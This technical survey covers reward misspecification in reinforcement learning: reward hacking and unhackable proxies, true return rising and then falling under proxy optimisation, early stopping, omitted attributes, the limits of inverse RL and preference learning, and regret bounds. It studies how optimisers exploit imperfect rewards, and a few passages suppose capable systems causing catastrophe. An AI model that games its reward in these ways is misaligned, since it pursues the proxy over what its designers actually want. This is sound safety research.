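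Theoretical work can treat the true reward as an unknown. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC distance to study how far a reward inferred from a person's behaviour can be from the true reward when the assumed model of that behaviour is slightly wrong.

The proofs for STARC assume finitely many states and actions, because norms on an infinite-dimensional space need not be within constant factors of each other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* extends EPIC's bound to continuous spaces, under an extra assumption about how smoothly the rewards vary.

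Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation STARC can require. VAL needs the value of a policy in every state, and estimating those values can take about as much computation as the policy training that reward distances are supposed to avoid. They also criticise EPIC and DARD for being sensitive to transitions missing from the data. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to EPIC's formula so that it works with small samples. In experiments ranging from grid worlds to the video game StarCraft II, it was better than the earlier distances at recognising which rewards came from the same agent, which is a different test from predicting regret.

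Soundness and completeness are strict requirements because they consider every pair of policies. The proxy with rewards 1, 0.1 and 0 has a distance of 0.37, yet optimising it fully causes no regret. The large loss occurs only if training starts from "always b" and stops at a particular mixture of a and c. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition of regret might allow more permissive distances.

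## Can a proxy be good enough that optimising it never hurts?

If policies can randomise freely, a proxy is always safe to optimise only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, gives them all the same return. With any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. But the loss may be tiny, and training may never make that change.

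### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and changing the policy to raise the return under one never lowers it under the other. One reward may still rank two policies as equal when the other does not.

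"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. In this setting, a proxy can safely leave rooms out if their combined true reward is no greater than that of any single room it includes.

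The first proxy is safe only because the robot is limited to eight fixed plans. Suppose it can also randomise among them. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen on 90% of days and nothing on the others, its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.8. Switching to cleaning only the attic every day raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

### Why randomising makes almost every proxy hackable

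A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy that randomises over all actions, together with every policy close enough to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any such set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all its policies identically.

The three-action example shows why. Its policies form a triangle with "always a", "always b" and "always c" at the corners. Policies with the same true return lie on a straight line across the triangle, and so do policies with the same proxy return. If the two lines through an interior policy cross at an angle, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The lines for an unhackable pair of rewards must therefore be parallel. Both returns must also rise in the same direction, or almost any change would raise one and lower the other. The two rewards therefore rank all policies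 the same way.

In larger problems the same argument works with occupancy measures, because return is linear in them. If two rewards rank a pair of policies in the set differently, they also rank some pair inside the open set differently, with the differences in return scaled down. Excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the policies whose return is within some small ε of the best still contain an open set. So do the policies that choose one action with probability at least 0.99 in every state.

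### Finite sets of policies

If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those that never randomise, there are usually unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into its negative. This reverses every strict preference, and each must become a tie before it reverses. At the first tie, the new reward treats some policies as equal that the true reward distinguishes, but it has not reversed any preference.

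The original theorem required only two policies with different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem to cover any finite set of policies whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one straight line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in order along the line, in the reverse order, or all equal. A reward that ties two policies with different occupancy measures must then tie all of them, so the resulting proxy is trivial. This applies to any set of just two policies, since two points always lie on a line.

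The three policies "always a", "always b" and "always c" meet this condition. If the true rewards for a, b and c are 1, 0.8 and 0, a proxy with rewards 1, 1 and 0 is unhackable on this set.

### A hackable proxy can be harmless

Unhackability doesn't guarantee small regret. The proxy with rewards 1, 1 and 0 gives a and b the same reward, so training may settle on b, whose normalised regret is 0.2. If the true reward of b were 0.1, the proxy would still be unhackable on the three fixed policies, but the normalised regret of b would be 0.9.

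Hackability does not imply large regret either. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives b a reward of 0.799 instead of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, "always b" has a true return of 8 and a proxy return of 7.99. A policy that chooses a with probability 0.7995 and otherwise c has a return of 7.995 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks it above "always b" even though its true return is lower. The pair is therefore hackable, but no change that raises the proxy return can lose more than 0.1% of the return range, and the proxy's best policy is also truly optimal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also makes the point that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy is good, bad or catastrophic.

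Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if training would never find one of them. For instance, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so a proxy that undervalues this does little harm. They worry more about simple policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward. Training may find these early, which could lead people to trust the proxy before the true return falls. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts only policies that do worse than the base policy under the true reward.

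### Imperfect transition models and the safe horizon

A robot may know the true reward but plan with an imperfect model of where its actions lead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the strictly opposite order to the real environment. As with rewards, on any set of policies that contains an open set, a model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the environment's or all policies tie in one of the two rankings.

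The proof has to be different because return is not linear in the transition probabilities. It compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises each return fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, some change raises one return and lowers the other. The paper proves that if they agree throughout an open set, the two rankings agree everywhere. The same proof covers hackable rewards.

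The theorem about finite sets has no counterpart for transition models. In one task with two states, the first policy earns 1 at every step, the second earns 0 at every step, and the third earns something in between. Every transition model ranks the three in the same order, so there is no unexploitable model with a different ranking.

The paper therefore also considers a weaker requirement, which ignores disagreements unless the model and the environment each prefer a different policy by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then there are no such disagreements if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

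H = ½ · ( 1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) )

For δ = 0.02 and ε = 1, this safe horizon is about 8.1, which allows a discount factor γ of up to about 0.876. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives 7.1. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and keeping ε = 1 requires δ to be about 0.0001.

The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. Within the safe horizon, every policy's return in the model is within ε of its true return. The order of two policies can therefore differ between model return and true return only if the gap between them is at most ε on at least one of the two measures. The policy that is optimal in the model also has a regret of at most 2ε. Its regret can exceed ε because a small gap in model return is enough to meet the condition, even when the gap in true return is large.

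A two-state example shows that the formula can't be improved in general, but it can be very loose for particular models. The paper gives two exploitable models of a three-state environment with γ = 0.9. Their largest disagreements are 0.66 and 4.35, but the formula rules out only disagreements above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

### How the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope of occupancy measures to explain how training on a proxy can first help and then hurt. Each corner of the polytope is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, and every other point is a weighted average of corners. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has dimension at most |S|(|A| − 1). With two states and two actions, it is therefore at most two-dimensional, and it has at most four corners.

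For example, suppose a robot handles small and large parcels, each equally likely to arrive next. The state is the kind of parcel, and the two actions are to move it fast or slowly. Let x be the probability that the robot moves a small parcel fast, and y the probability that it moves a large one fast. The robot's choices don't affect which parcel comes next, so the polytope is a square, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis.

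Moving slowly earns nothing. Moving a small parcel fast has a true reward of 1, but moving a large one fast has a true reward of −0.5, because large parcels tend to break. The proxy rewards speed alone, with 1 for a small parcel and 0.5 for a large one. On the square, the proxy return rises fastest to the right and slightly up, while the true return rises fastest to the right and slightly down. The angle between these two directions is about 53°.

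Training starts in the middle of the square and follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. The table shows the average rewards per step, up to a constant factor.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy | True | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Right-hand edge | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
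| Top right corner | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

At first the path follows the proxy's direction, and the true return rises too because the angle between the rewards is less than 90°. At the right-hand edge, the robot already moves every small parcel fast. The only way to raise the proxy return further is to move up the edge, where the robot moves more large parcels fast, but this lowers the true return. The true return is highest at the bottom right corner, where the robot moves only small parcels fast.

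In larger problems, the path meets one face of the polytope after another. Each time, it bends further away from the proxy's direction, so the true return becomes more likely to fall as training goes on. Meeting a face doesn't always lower the true return, though. If moving large parcels fast had a true reward of 1, the true return would keep rising along the edge.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between two rewards after removing the parts that don't affect any comparison between policies. This angle is equivalent to a STARC distance up to constant factors, and it is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way. Any larger angle makes two non-trivial rewards hackable, but the shape of the polytope determines whether training reaches a point where the true return falls.

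To find out how often this happens, they generated small environments such as grids, trees and random decision processes. In each, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by moving from it towards the other in steps. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. In further experiments, larger angles tended to go with larger drops, with a correlation of 0.29, while the number of states had no significant effect. The 19.3% figure applies to these random proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often a reward model or a hand-written proxy would fail.

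### Stopping before the true return falls

If we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, we can stop before any drop. A step can't lower the true return if the angle between the step and the proxy's direction is at most 90° − θ. If it is larger, some reward within θ of the proxy would fall. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy reward)

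With the correct angle of 53°, the limit for the parcel robot is 37°. The path up the edge is at 63° to the proxy's direction, so training stops at the edge, with a normalised regret of 0.25 instead of 0.33. Under steepest ascent these angles never shrink, so later steps would also exceed the limit. The policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case return of any policy on the path, over the possible true rewards of a given size.

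Even if optimising the proxy never lowers the true return, the regret may not be small. Karwowski and colleagues project both rewards and scale them to length 1, then bound the regret by the polytope's diameter minus the product of cos θ and the distance travelled. For the parcel robot at the edge, this guarantees only that the normalised regret is below about 0.8. Their proof also assumes that the true return keeps rising in proportion to cos θ, which is certain only until the path meets its first face.

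Caution also increases regret when the true reward is favourable. If moving any parcel fast had a true reward of 1, the angle would be only 18°. A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 53° would still stop at the edge, with a normalised regret of 0.125, although further training would have reduced the regret to 0.

In the experiments, the rule eliminated every drop, but it also produced much less true reward than full training, even though the researchers gave it the actual angle. The table averages the results for two training methods, which were very similar.

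| Environment | Mean true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 43% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 37% |
| Plain grid | 30% | 21% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random decision process | 10% | 0.1% |

Individual results ranged from losing all the reward to gaining a large amount. A line fitted to the cases where full training caused a drop suggests that stopping early helped on average only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the return range. The rule is therefore most useful when a fall in the true return would be much worse than a missed improvement.

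If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the rule gives no protection. For the parcel robot, an assumed angle of 20° would set the limit at 70°. The path up the edge would then pass the test, and training would continue to the corner, with the full drop. An assumed angle that is too large only makes training stop sooner than necessary.

Finding a safe θ requires information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. They also suggest collecting more information each time the rule stops training, using it to improve the proxy, and then continuing. They prove that this reaches the optimal policy if the remaining angle shrinks towards zero and the stated limit on it is always correct. They also propose a form of regularised training that maximises the worst-case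 return directly.

### Proxies that leave something out

Some proxies are wrong because they omit things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where the true reward depends on several attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two, which are easier to measure. The attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below 0. Optimising the proxy shifts resources to revenue and engagement. The true reward first rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, where all four attributes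 equal 5. If the system continues until the proxy is at its maximum, the attributes end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the true reward falls to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits some attributes of the true reward eventually pushes the true reward below any chosen level. The proof requires that more of any attribute always increases the true reward and uses more resources, and that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the optimiser must push the proxy as high as it can go. For any level of true reward, the feasible states that reach it must also form a compact set, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.

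The proof starts with the set of all feasible states whose true reward is at least the chosen level. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy reward. In that state, slightly lowering an attribute the proxy omits frees resources to raise one it includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy reward, so it must lie outside the set. An optimiser that fully maximises the proxy therefore reaches a state whose true reward is below the chosen level.

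The compactness condition is essential. If the resource limit applied to the plain sum of the four attributes, each unit of well-being could be exchanged for exactly one unit of revenue, and the exchange would never lower the true reward. A sufficient condition, along with some technical assumptions, is that extra units of each attribute add less and less true reward for the resources they use, eventually almost none.

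Falling "below any chosen level" also doesn't mean that normalised regret approaches 1. In this model, letting an omitted attribute fall further lowers the worst possible outcome too, so the range we divide by grows along with the loss. In a finite MDP, returns can't fall without limit.

The losses disappear if the system can hold every omitted attribute constant and the proxy is accurate for the rest. But this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed what the proxy omits. Alternatively, people can update the proxy regularly to include whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement, up to a point, if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

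Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed proxies that reward outcomes rather than actions. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over, whereas an extremely capable one maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

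Marklund and colleagues note that most reported cases of reward hacking have been benign. Their threshold for catastrophe lies between the result of acting with no information and the result of optimising an unrelated reward. A system that minimised the true reward could do far worse than either, so an outcome could count as catastrophic while its normalised regret is well below 1.

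## Can more data make a learned reward close enough?

More data can make a learned reward close enough only if the problem is too little data. A larger sample reduces chance errors, but some rewards would produce exactly the same data, and no sample size can tell them apart. If the learning program makes a wrong assumption about how the data arose, more data makes it settle more firmly on a wrong reward.

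### What demonstrations leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. In the three-action example, a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. Suppose the demonstrator always chooses a. A million such choices show that a is best, but they are as consistent with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.8 as with the true rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an unlimited amount of each kind of data would leave undetermined about the reward. If the demonstrator is optimal and takes every optimal action with positive probability, the full policy reveals only which actions are optimal in each state. That is enough if the goal is an optimal policy for the same environment. But as the discussion of EPIC showed, a reward that correctly identifies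 only the best option can lead to the worst one if the best becomes unavailable.

The demonstrator has to show all the optimal actions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so if ties could go any way, it would explain any behaviour, and optimising it could produce any policy. Skalse proves that no other rule for breaking ties is enough to recover the optimal policies. An optimal demonstrator may also avoid parts of the environment. If a robot never enters the loading bay, the reward there could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make entering attractive.

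Demonstrators who make mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the best return achievable after that action and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. With β = 5, this demonstrator chooses a 72.7% of the time, b 26.8% and c 0.5%. The logarithm of the ratio of the first two frequencies is 1, and dividing it by β gives 0.2, which is exactly the difference in Q between a and b.

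Unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determine the reward except for potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and the rewards of transitions that can never occur. These differences don't change normalised regret in the demonstrator's environment, so the optimal policy for the learned reward has a regret of 0. The same is true for a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

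### What preferences leave open

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons instead. The standard assumption is that a person who compares two pieces of behaviour with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the first with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

With β = 1, a difference of 1 in return gives a probability of 73%. Repeating a comparison many times reveals this probability, and therefore the exact difference in return.

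Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited data determine the reward of every possible transition if people can compare pieces of runs of any length, including a single step against no step at all. Comparing only whole runs from the start leaves some potential shaping undetermined, but this is harmless. For language models, Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward between responses. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, and it doesn't affect regret because the policy can't choose its prompts.

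A person who never makes a mistake can be less informative than one who sometimes does. Suppose a robot makes a single delivery, which is worth 1 if the parcel arrives intact and on time, 0.8 if it is late and 0 if it is broken. An error-free person always prefers on time to late and late to broken, but those answers also fit rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0. Suppose the robot learns these rewards and must choose between a slow route, which always makes the parcel late, and a fast one, which breaks it half the time. The slow route is worth 0.8 and the fast one 0.5 under the true reward, but 0.1 and 0.5 under the learned one. The robot therefore takes the fast route, the worse of the two, and has a normalised regret of 1.

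More comparisons of this kind would not help, because they reveal only the order of people's preferences, not how much they care about each outcome. Asking people to compare gambles, such as a guaranteed delay with a 50% risk of breakage, would supply that information. Noisy answers supply it too, but only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula. If people make mistakes for other reasons, such as fatigue, the program will wrongly treat their error rates as evidence of how much they care.

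### When the environment changes

Redistribution over next states is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. On the wet floor, where the robot moves nine times out of ten, rewards of 100 for moving and −891 for spinning its wheels have the same average as rewards of 1 and 0. If the floor gets slightly wetter and the probability of moving falls to 0.89, the average of 1 and 0 falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, but the average of 100 and −891 falls to −9.01, so a robot maximising the more extreme rewards would stand still.

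Skalse proves that this can happen after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. Whatever the true reward is, the original data also fit pairs of rewards whose policy rankings in the new environment are opposite or arbitrarily close to opposite. No policy can do well under both rewards in such a pair, so the data can't guarantee a normalised regret below 0.5 in the new environment, as with a reward and its negative.

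The example needs extreme rewards, and a program biased towards simple or moderate reward functions might never return one. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the next state, rules out redistribution. Shaping can still cause problems, because it then depends on the average potential of the next state, which changes with the transition probabilities. Any such restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments, since rewards that look the same in one may look different in another.

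### A wrong model of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, a program has to assume how the two are related. Skalse and Abate study what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. They measure errors with a STARC distance, which runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

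Suppose a demonstrator discounts with γ = 0.9, but the program assumes 0.91. As before, the reward is −1 for driving to the charger, 0.5 for each step of waiting there, and 0 for staying in the corridor. Giving the charger a potential of 100 produces a second reward function, with 89 for driving and −9.5 for each step of waiting. At γ = 0.9, charging has a return of 3.5 under both reward functions, so the demonstrations are the same. At γ = 0.91, charging has a return of about 4.1 under the first and −7.1 under the second, so staying in the corridor is better under the second.

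The program receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same answer. That answer can't be close to both possible true rewards when judged at γ = 0.91. Judging at γ = 0.9 doesn't solve the problem, because the rewards that fit the data under the program's assumed γ = 0.91 then conflict with one another.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more between the learned and the true reward, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The figure comes from the triangle inequality, since any learned reward must be at least 0.5 from one of two possible true rewards that are at distance 1 from each other. A small error in the transition probabilities has the same consequence. In practice, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

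Not every wrong assumption is harmful. A wrong β merely rescales the learned reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. If the three rewards are 0.001, 0.0008 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 5 chooses c 33.2% of the time. If they are −0.001, −0.0008 and 0, it chooses c 33.4% of the time. Telling these opposite rewards apart would take hundreds of thousands of choices, and a slight habit unrelated to the reward could hide the difference. Requiring the reward function to have a fixed overall size doesn't help, because shaping can supply the required size without changing behaviour. The raw loss from such a mistake is tiny, though, because the demonstrator has almost no preference between the actions.

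These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to establish them. Skalse and Abate suggest asking instead how likely a large error is when the true reward comes from a known distribution. One could also try to learn the demonstrator's habits together with the reward, but Skalse and Abate cite a result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a program can't infer both from a single set of behaviour just by preferring the simplest joint explanation.

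### How fast regret falls with more samples

Suppose now that the assumptions about the data are right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse a program that learns from a fixed set of scored responses. The base policy writes a few responses to each of many prompts, and each response receives a noisy numerical score. The program considers K candidate reward functions and picks the one with the smallest squared error on these scores. It then chooses responses pessimistically, avoiding those that the data cover badly. Leaving out constants, its regret is at most about

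√(C · E) + r · √(C · log K / N)

Here N is the number of scored responses and r is the largest possible reward. C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, which is large if the data seldom contain that policy's responses. The logarithm of K measures how many candidates the data must rule out. E is the approximation error, the mean squared error of the best candidate on the data distribution, and is 0 if the true reward is among the candidates.

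For example, let C = 10, r = 1 and log K = 100, so there are about 10^43 candidates. With 100,000 scored responses the second term is 0.1, and with 400,000 it is 0.05. If the best candidate has a typical error of 0.01, then E = 0.0001 and the first term is about 0.03, however much data there is.

The formula assumes that the number of responses per prompt stays limited. Part of the error shrinks only with the number of different prompts, because a thousand responses to one prompt may provide little information about another. If the program picks the response with the highest predicted reward, C must also account for poorly covered responses that some candidate ranks first.

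### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, attribute the approximation error to candidate reward functions that are too simple. For instance, if all the candidates are linear and the true reward is not, even the best candidate stays wrong with unlimited, noiseless data.

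Lee and colleagues prove that for every program there is a problem in which the expected regret is at least 1/48 of the sum above, with logarithms to base 2. This holds even if the program can return any policy, including one that matches none of the candidates. The result requires C to be at least 2, E at most r²/(32C), and N at least C log₂ K.

In the numerical example, the part due to approximation error is then at least about 0.0007, while the upper bound with its constants is about 0.08. Its true value could lie anywhere in this range. The difficult problem spreads the approximation error over many prompts and adds more prompts as N grows, so the theorem doesn't show that regret stays high in any one fixed problem.

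Some approximation errors do no harm if the learning method handles them correctly. Lee and colleagues compare pointwise learning, which fits each score separately, with pairwise learning, which fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. In one of their examples, one of two prompts gets much higher scores whatever the response, but response A scores 0.125 higher than response B for both prompts. Neither candidate reward function depends on the prompt.

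| Prompt and response | Share of data | True reward | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring, A | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| High-scoring, B | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| Low-scoring, A | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Low-scoring, B | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.5625 |

Candidate 1 ranks the responses correctly but has a mean squared error of 0.28. Candidate 2 gives each response its average score in the data, which lowers the error to 0.11. B has the higher average only because it appears more often with the high-scoring prompt. Pointwise learning therefore selects candidate 2, and the resulting policy always chooses B, with a normalised regret of 1. More data make this mistake more likely, and with 100 sampled prompts the chance of avoiding it is below 0.0002.

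Pairwise learning subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's effect cancels. The true difference between A and B is 0.125. Candidate 1 predicts exactly that, and candidate 2 predicts −0.25. The scores here have no noise, so one prompt with both responses in the data is enough to pick candidate 1 and reduce the regret to 0.

This works because the approximation error is the same for every response to a given prompt. If a reward model overrates long responses, subtracting scores generally won't remove the error. Pairwise learning also discards information. When the data rarely contain both a good and a bad response to the same prompt, most score differences are uninformative, but the scores may still show which kinds of response are good. In simulations of this situation with a linear reward, pointwise learning had lower regret when the prompts had no separate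 effect on the scores. As that effect grew, pairwise learning eventually had lower regret.

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using three existing reward models as the true reward. They trained linear scorers on 800 prompts and used them to choose responses to 200 others. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, pairwise learning had lower regret than the other method for all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

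### How linear models can amplify a small error

Suppose a linear model predicts the reward of a response as a weighted sum of d features, and some weights w give predictions within ε of the true reward for every response. If the program used w, the bound for uniform error would limit its regret to 2ε. But it has to estimate the weights from data, and the estimate can be much worse than w.

Let φ(a) be the feature vector of response a, let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data, and let e(b) be the error that w leaves on response b. With unlimited data, least squares gives weights that differ from w by Σ⁻¹ times the average of φ(b)e(b). The prediction for a therefore shifts by the average over b of φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(b)e(b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this shift is at most

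ε · √(φ(a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(a))

The quantity under the root averages exactly d over the data, so it must be at least d for some response. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved, in a classical theorem that Lee and colleagues use, that the best choice of data keeps it at or below d for every response. The prediction error is then at most (1 + √d)ε, and the regret at most twice that. Liu and colleagues give the feature dimension of the language model LLaMA 7B as 4,096. The square root is 64, so the bound on regret rises from 2ε to 130ε with the best choice of data, and is higher with badly chosen data.

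The growth with √d also affects methods other than least squares. Suppose a million responses have feature vectors with 4,096 entries, each either 1/64 or −1/64. Random signs usually make two such vectors almost perpendicular, and some choice of signs keeps the dot product of every pair between −0.12 and 0.12. Suppose also that one response, whose identity is hidden, has a true reward of 1 and all the others have a true reward of 0. Using that response's features as weights predicts its reward exactly and the others to within 0.12.

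Yet finding responses that score 0 doesn't help a program locate the good one. After trying half a million responses, it still has an even chance of having missed the good one. If it has, it loses 1, which is more than eight times the approximation error. For a fixed number of responses, the ratio of this loss to the approximation error grows in proportion to √d. Du and colleagues (2020) and Lattimore and colleagues (2020) prove lower bounds for linear models in which small errors like these make a near-optimal action hard to find.

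### Matching an expert without learning the reward

Sometimes the program doesn't need to identify the reward at all. In apprenticeship learning, the approach of Abbeel and Ng (2004), it looks for a policy that produces the same features as an expert's policy. For a warehouse robot, the features might be parcels delivered, metres driven and collisions. Let f(π) be the list of their expected discounted totals under policy π. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w of length at most 1, and that f(π) is within ε of the expert's totals. Then

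J(expert) − J(π) = w · (f(expert) − f(π))

≤ ‖w‖ · ‖f(expert) − f(π)‖ ≤ ε

The first line holds because return is linear in the reward, and the second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The regret of π is therefore at most the expert's regret plus ε. If the expert's normalised regret is 0.05, the return range is 10 and ε = 0.2, then the normalised regret of π is at most 0.07.

Ambiguity about the reward does no harm here, because the same policy is nearly as good as the expert for any weights within the limit. This holds even for a reward and its negative, since the policy gets about the same return as the expert under either one.

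The number of demonstrations needed is also modest. Suppose there are 20 features, each between 0 and 1 at every step. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,300 independent demonstrations are enough to estimate every feature's total to within 5% of its largest possible value, with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of features adds only about 140 demonstrations. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, an error of that size in every total changes the return by at most 5% of its largest possible value.

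The guarantee is relative to the expert, so copying a poor expert gives a poor policy. It also applies only in the environment where the totals match. Someone also has to list the right features. If the robot's list leaves out how close it drives to people, its policy can match the expert on deliveries, distance and collisions while still driving close enough to frighten people.

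## Which training methods guarantee something about the true reward?

Apprenticeship learning bounds a policy's regret relative to an expert's. Most guarantees for training on a proxy instead compare the trained policy with the base policy. The methods differ mainly in how they keep the policy close to behaviour where the proxy is reliable, and in what the designer must know for the guarantee to hold.

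### From improvement to regret

If we add and subtract the base policy's return in the definition of regret and divide by the return range, we get

normalised regret of π = normalised regret of base policy − (J(π) − J(base)) / return range

Suppose that in the three-action example, where the true rewards for a, b and c are 1, 0.8 and 0, the base policy chooses them with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. With γ = 0.9, its return is 8.91 and the return range is 10, so its normalised regret is 0.109. A guaranteed improvement of at least 0.5 in return brings the normalised regret down to 0.059 or less. Someone who doesn't know the base policy's regret learns only that regret fell by at least 0.05, and can't tell whether it started at 0.109 or 0.9.

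A guarantee that training does not lower the true return is easier to convert into a bound on normalised regret, because the conversion doesn't involve the return range. The trained policy's normalised regret is then at most the base policy's, which is reassuring only if the base policy is good.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above 0 on the state-action pairs the base policy visits. On other pairs, the two rewards may differ by any amount. A reward model with a low mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour meets this condition. If the error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε.

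Let G be the trained policy's improvement in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. This is the trained policy's coverage coefficient minus 1, with the base policy's behaviour as the data. The improvement in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy, is then at least

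(1/r) · ( G − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the trained policy is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). This mean equals G minus r times the true improvement, and rearranging gives the bound.

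For example, let r = 0.9 and G = 0.8. If the divergence is 1, the square root is 0.44 and the guaranteed improvement is 0.40 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the square root is 0.87, which is more than G, so the bound guarantees no improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure return as average reward per step. For the base policy in the three-action example, the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.134 and the per-step return range is 1. An improvement of 0.40 standard deviations would therefore reduce normalised regret by about 0.054, from 0.109 to 0.055.

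The bound suggests training the policy to maximise the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. The earlier proxy, which overrates action c at 1.1 and is otherwise exact, has a correlation of 0.60 with the true reward under the base policy. Without the penalty, the best policy under this proxy always chooses c and has a normalised regret of 1. With the penalty, the best policy chooses action a 97% of the time and c 3% of the time, which lowers the regret to 0.03.

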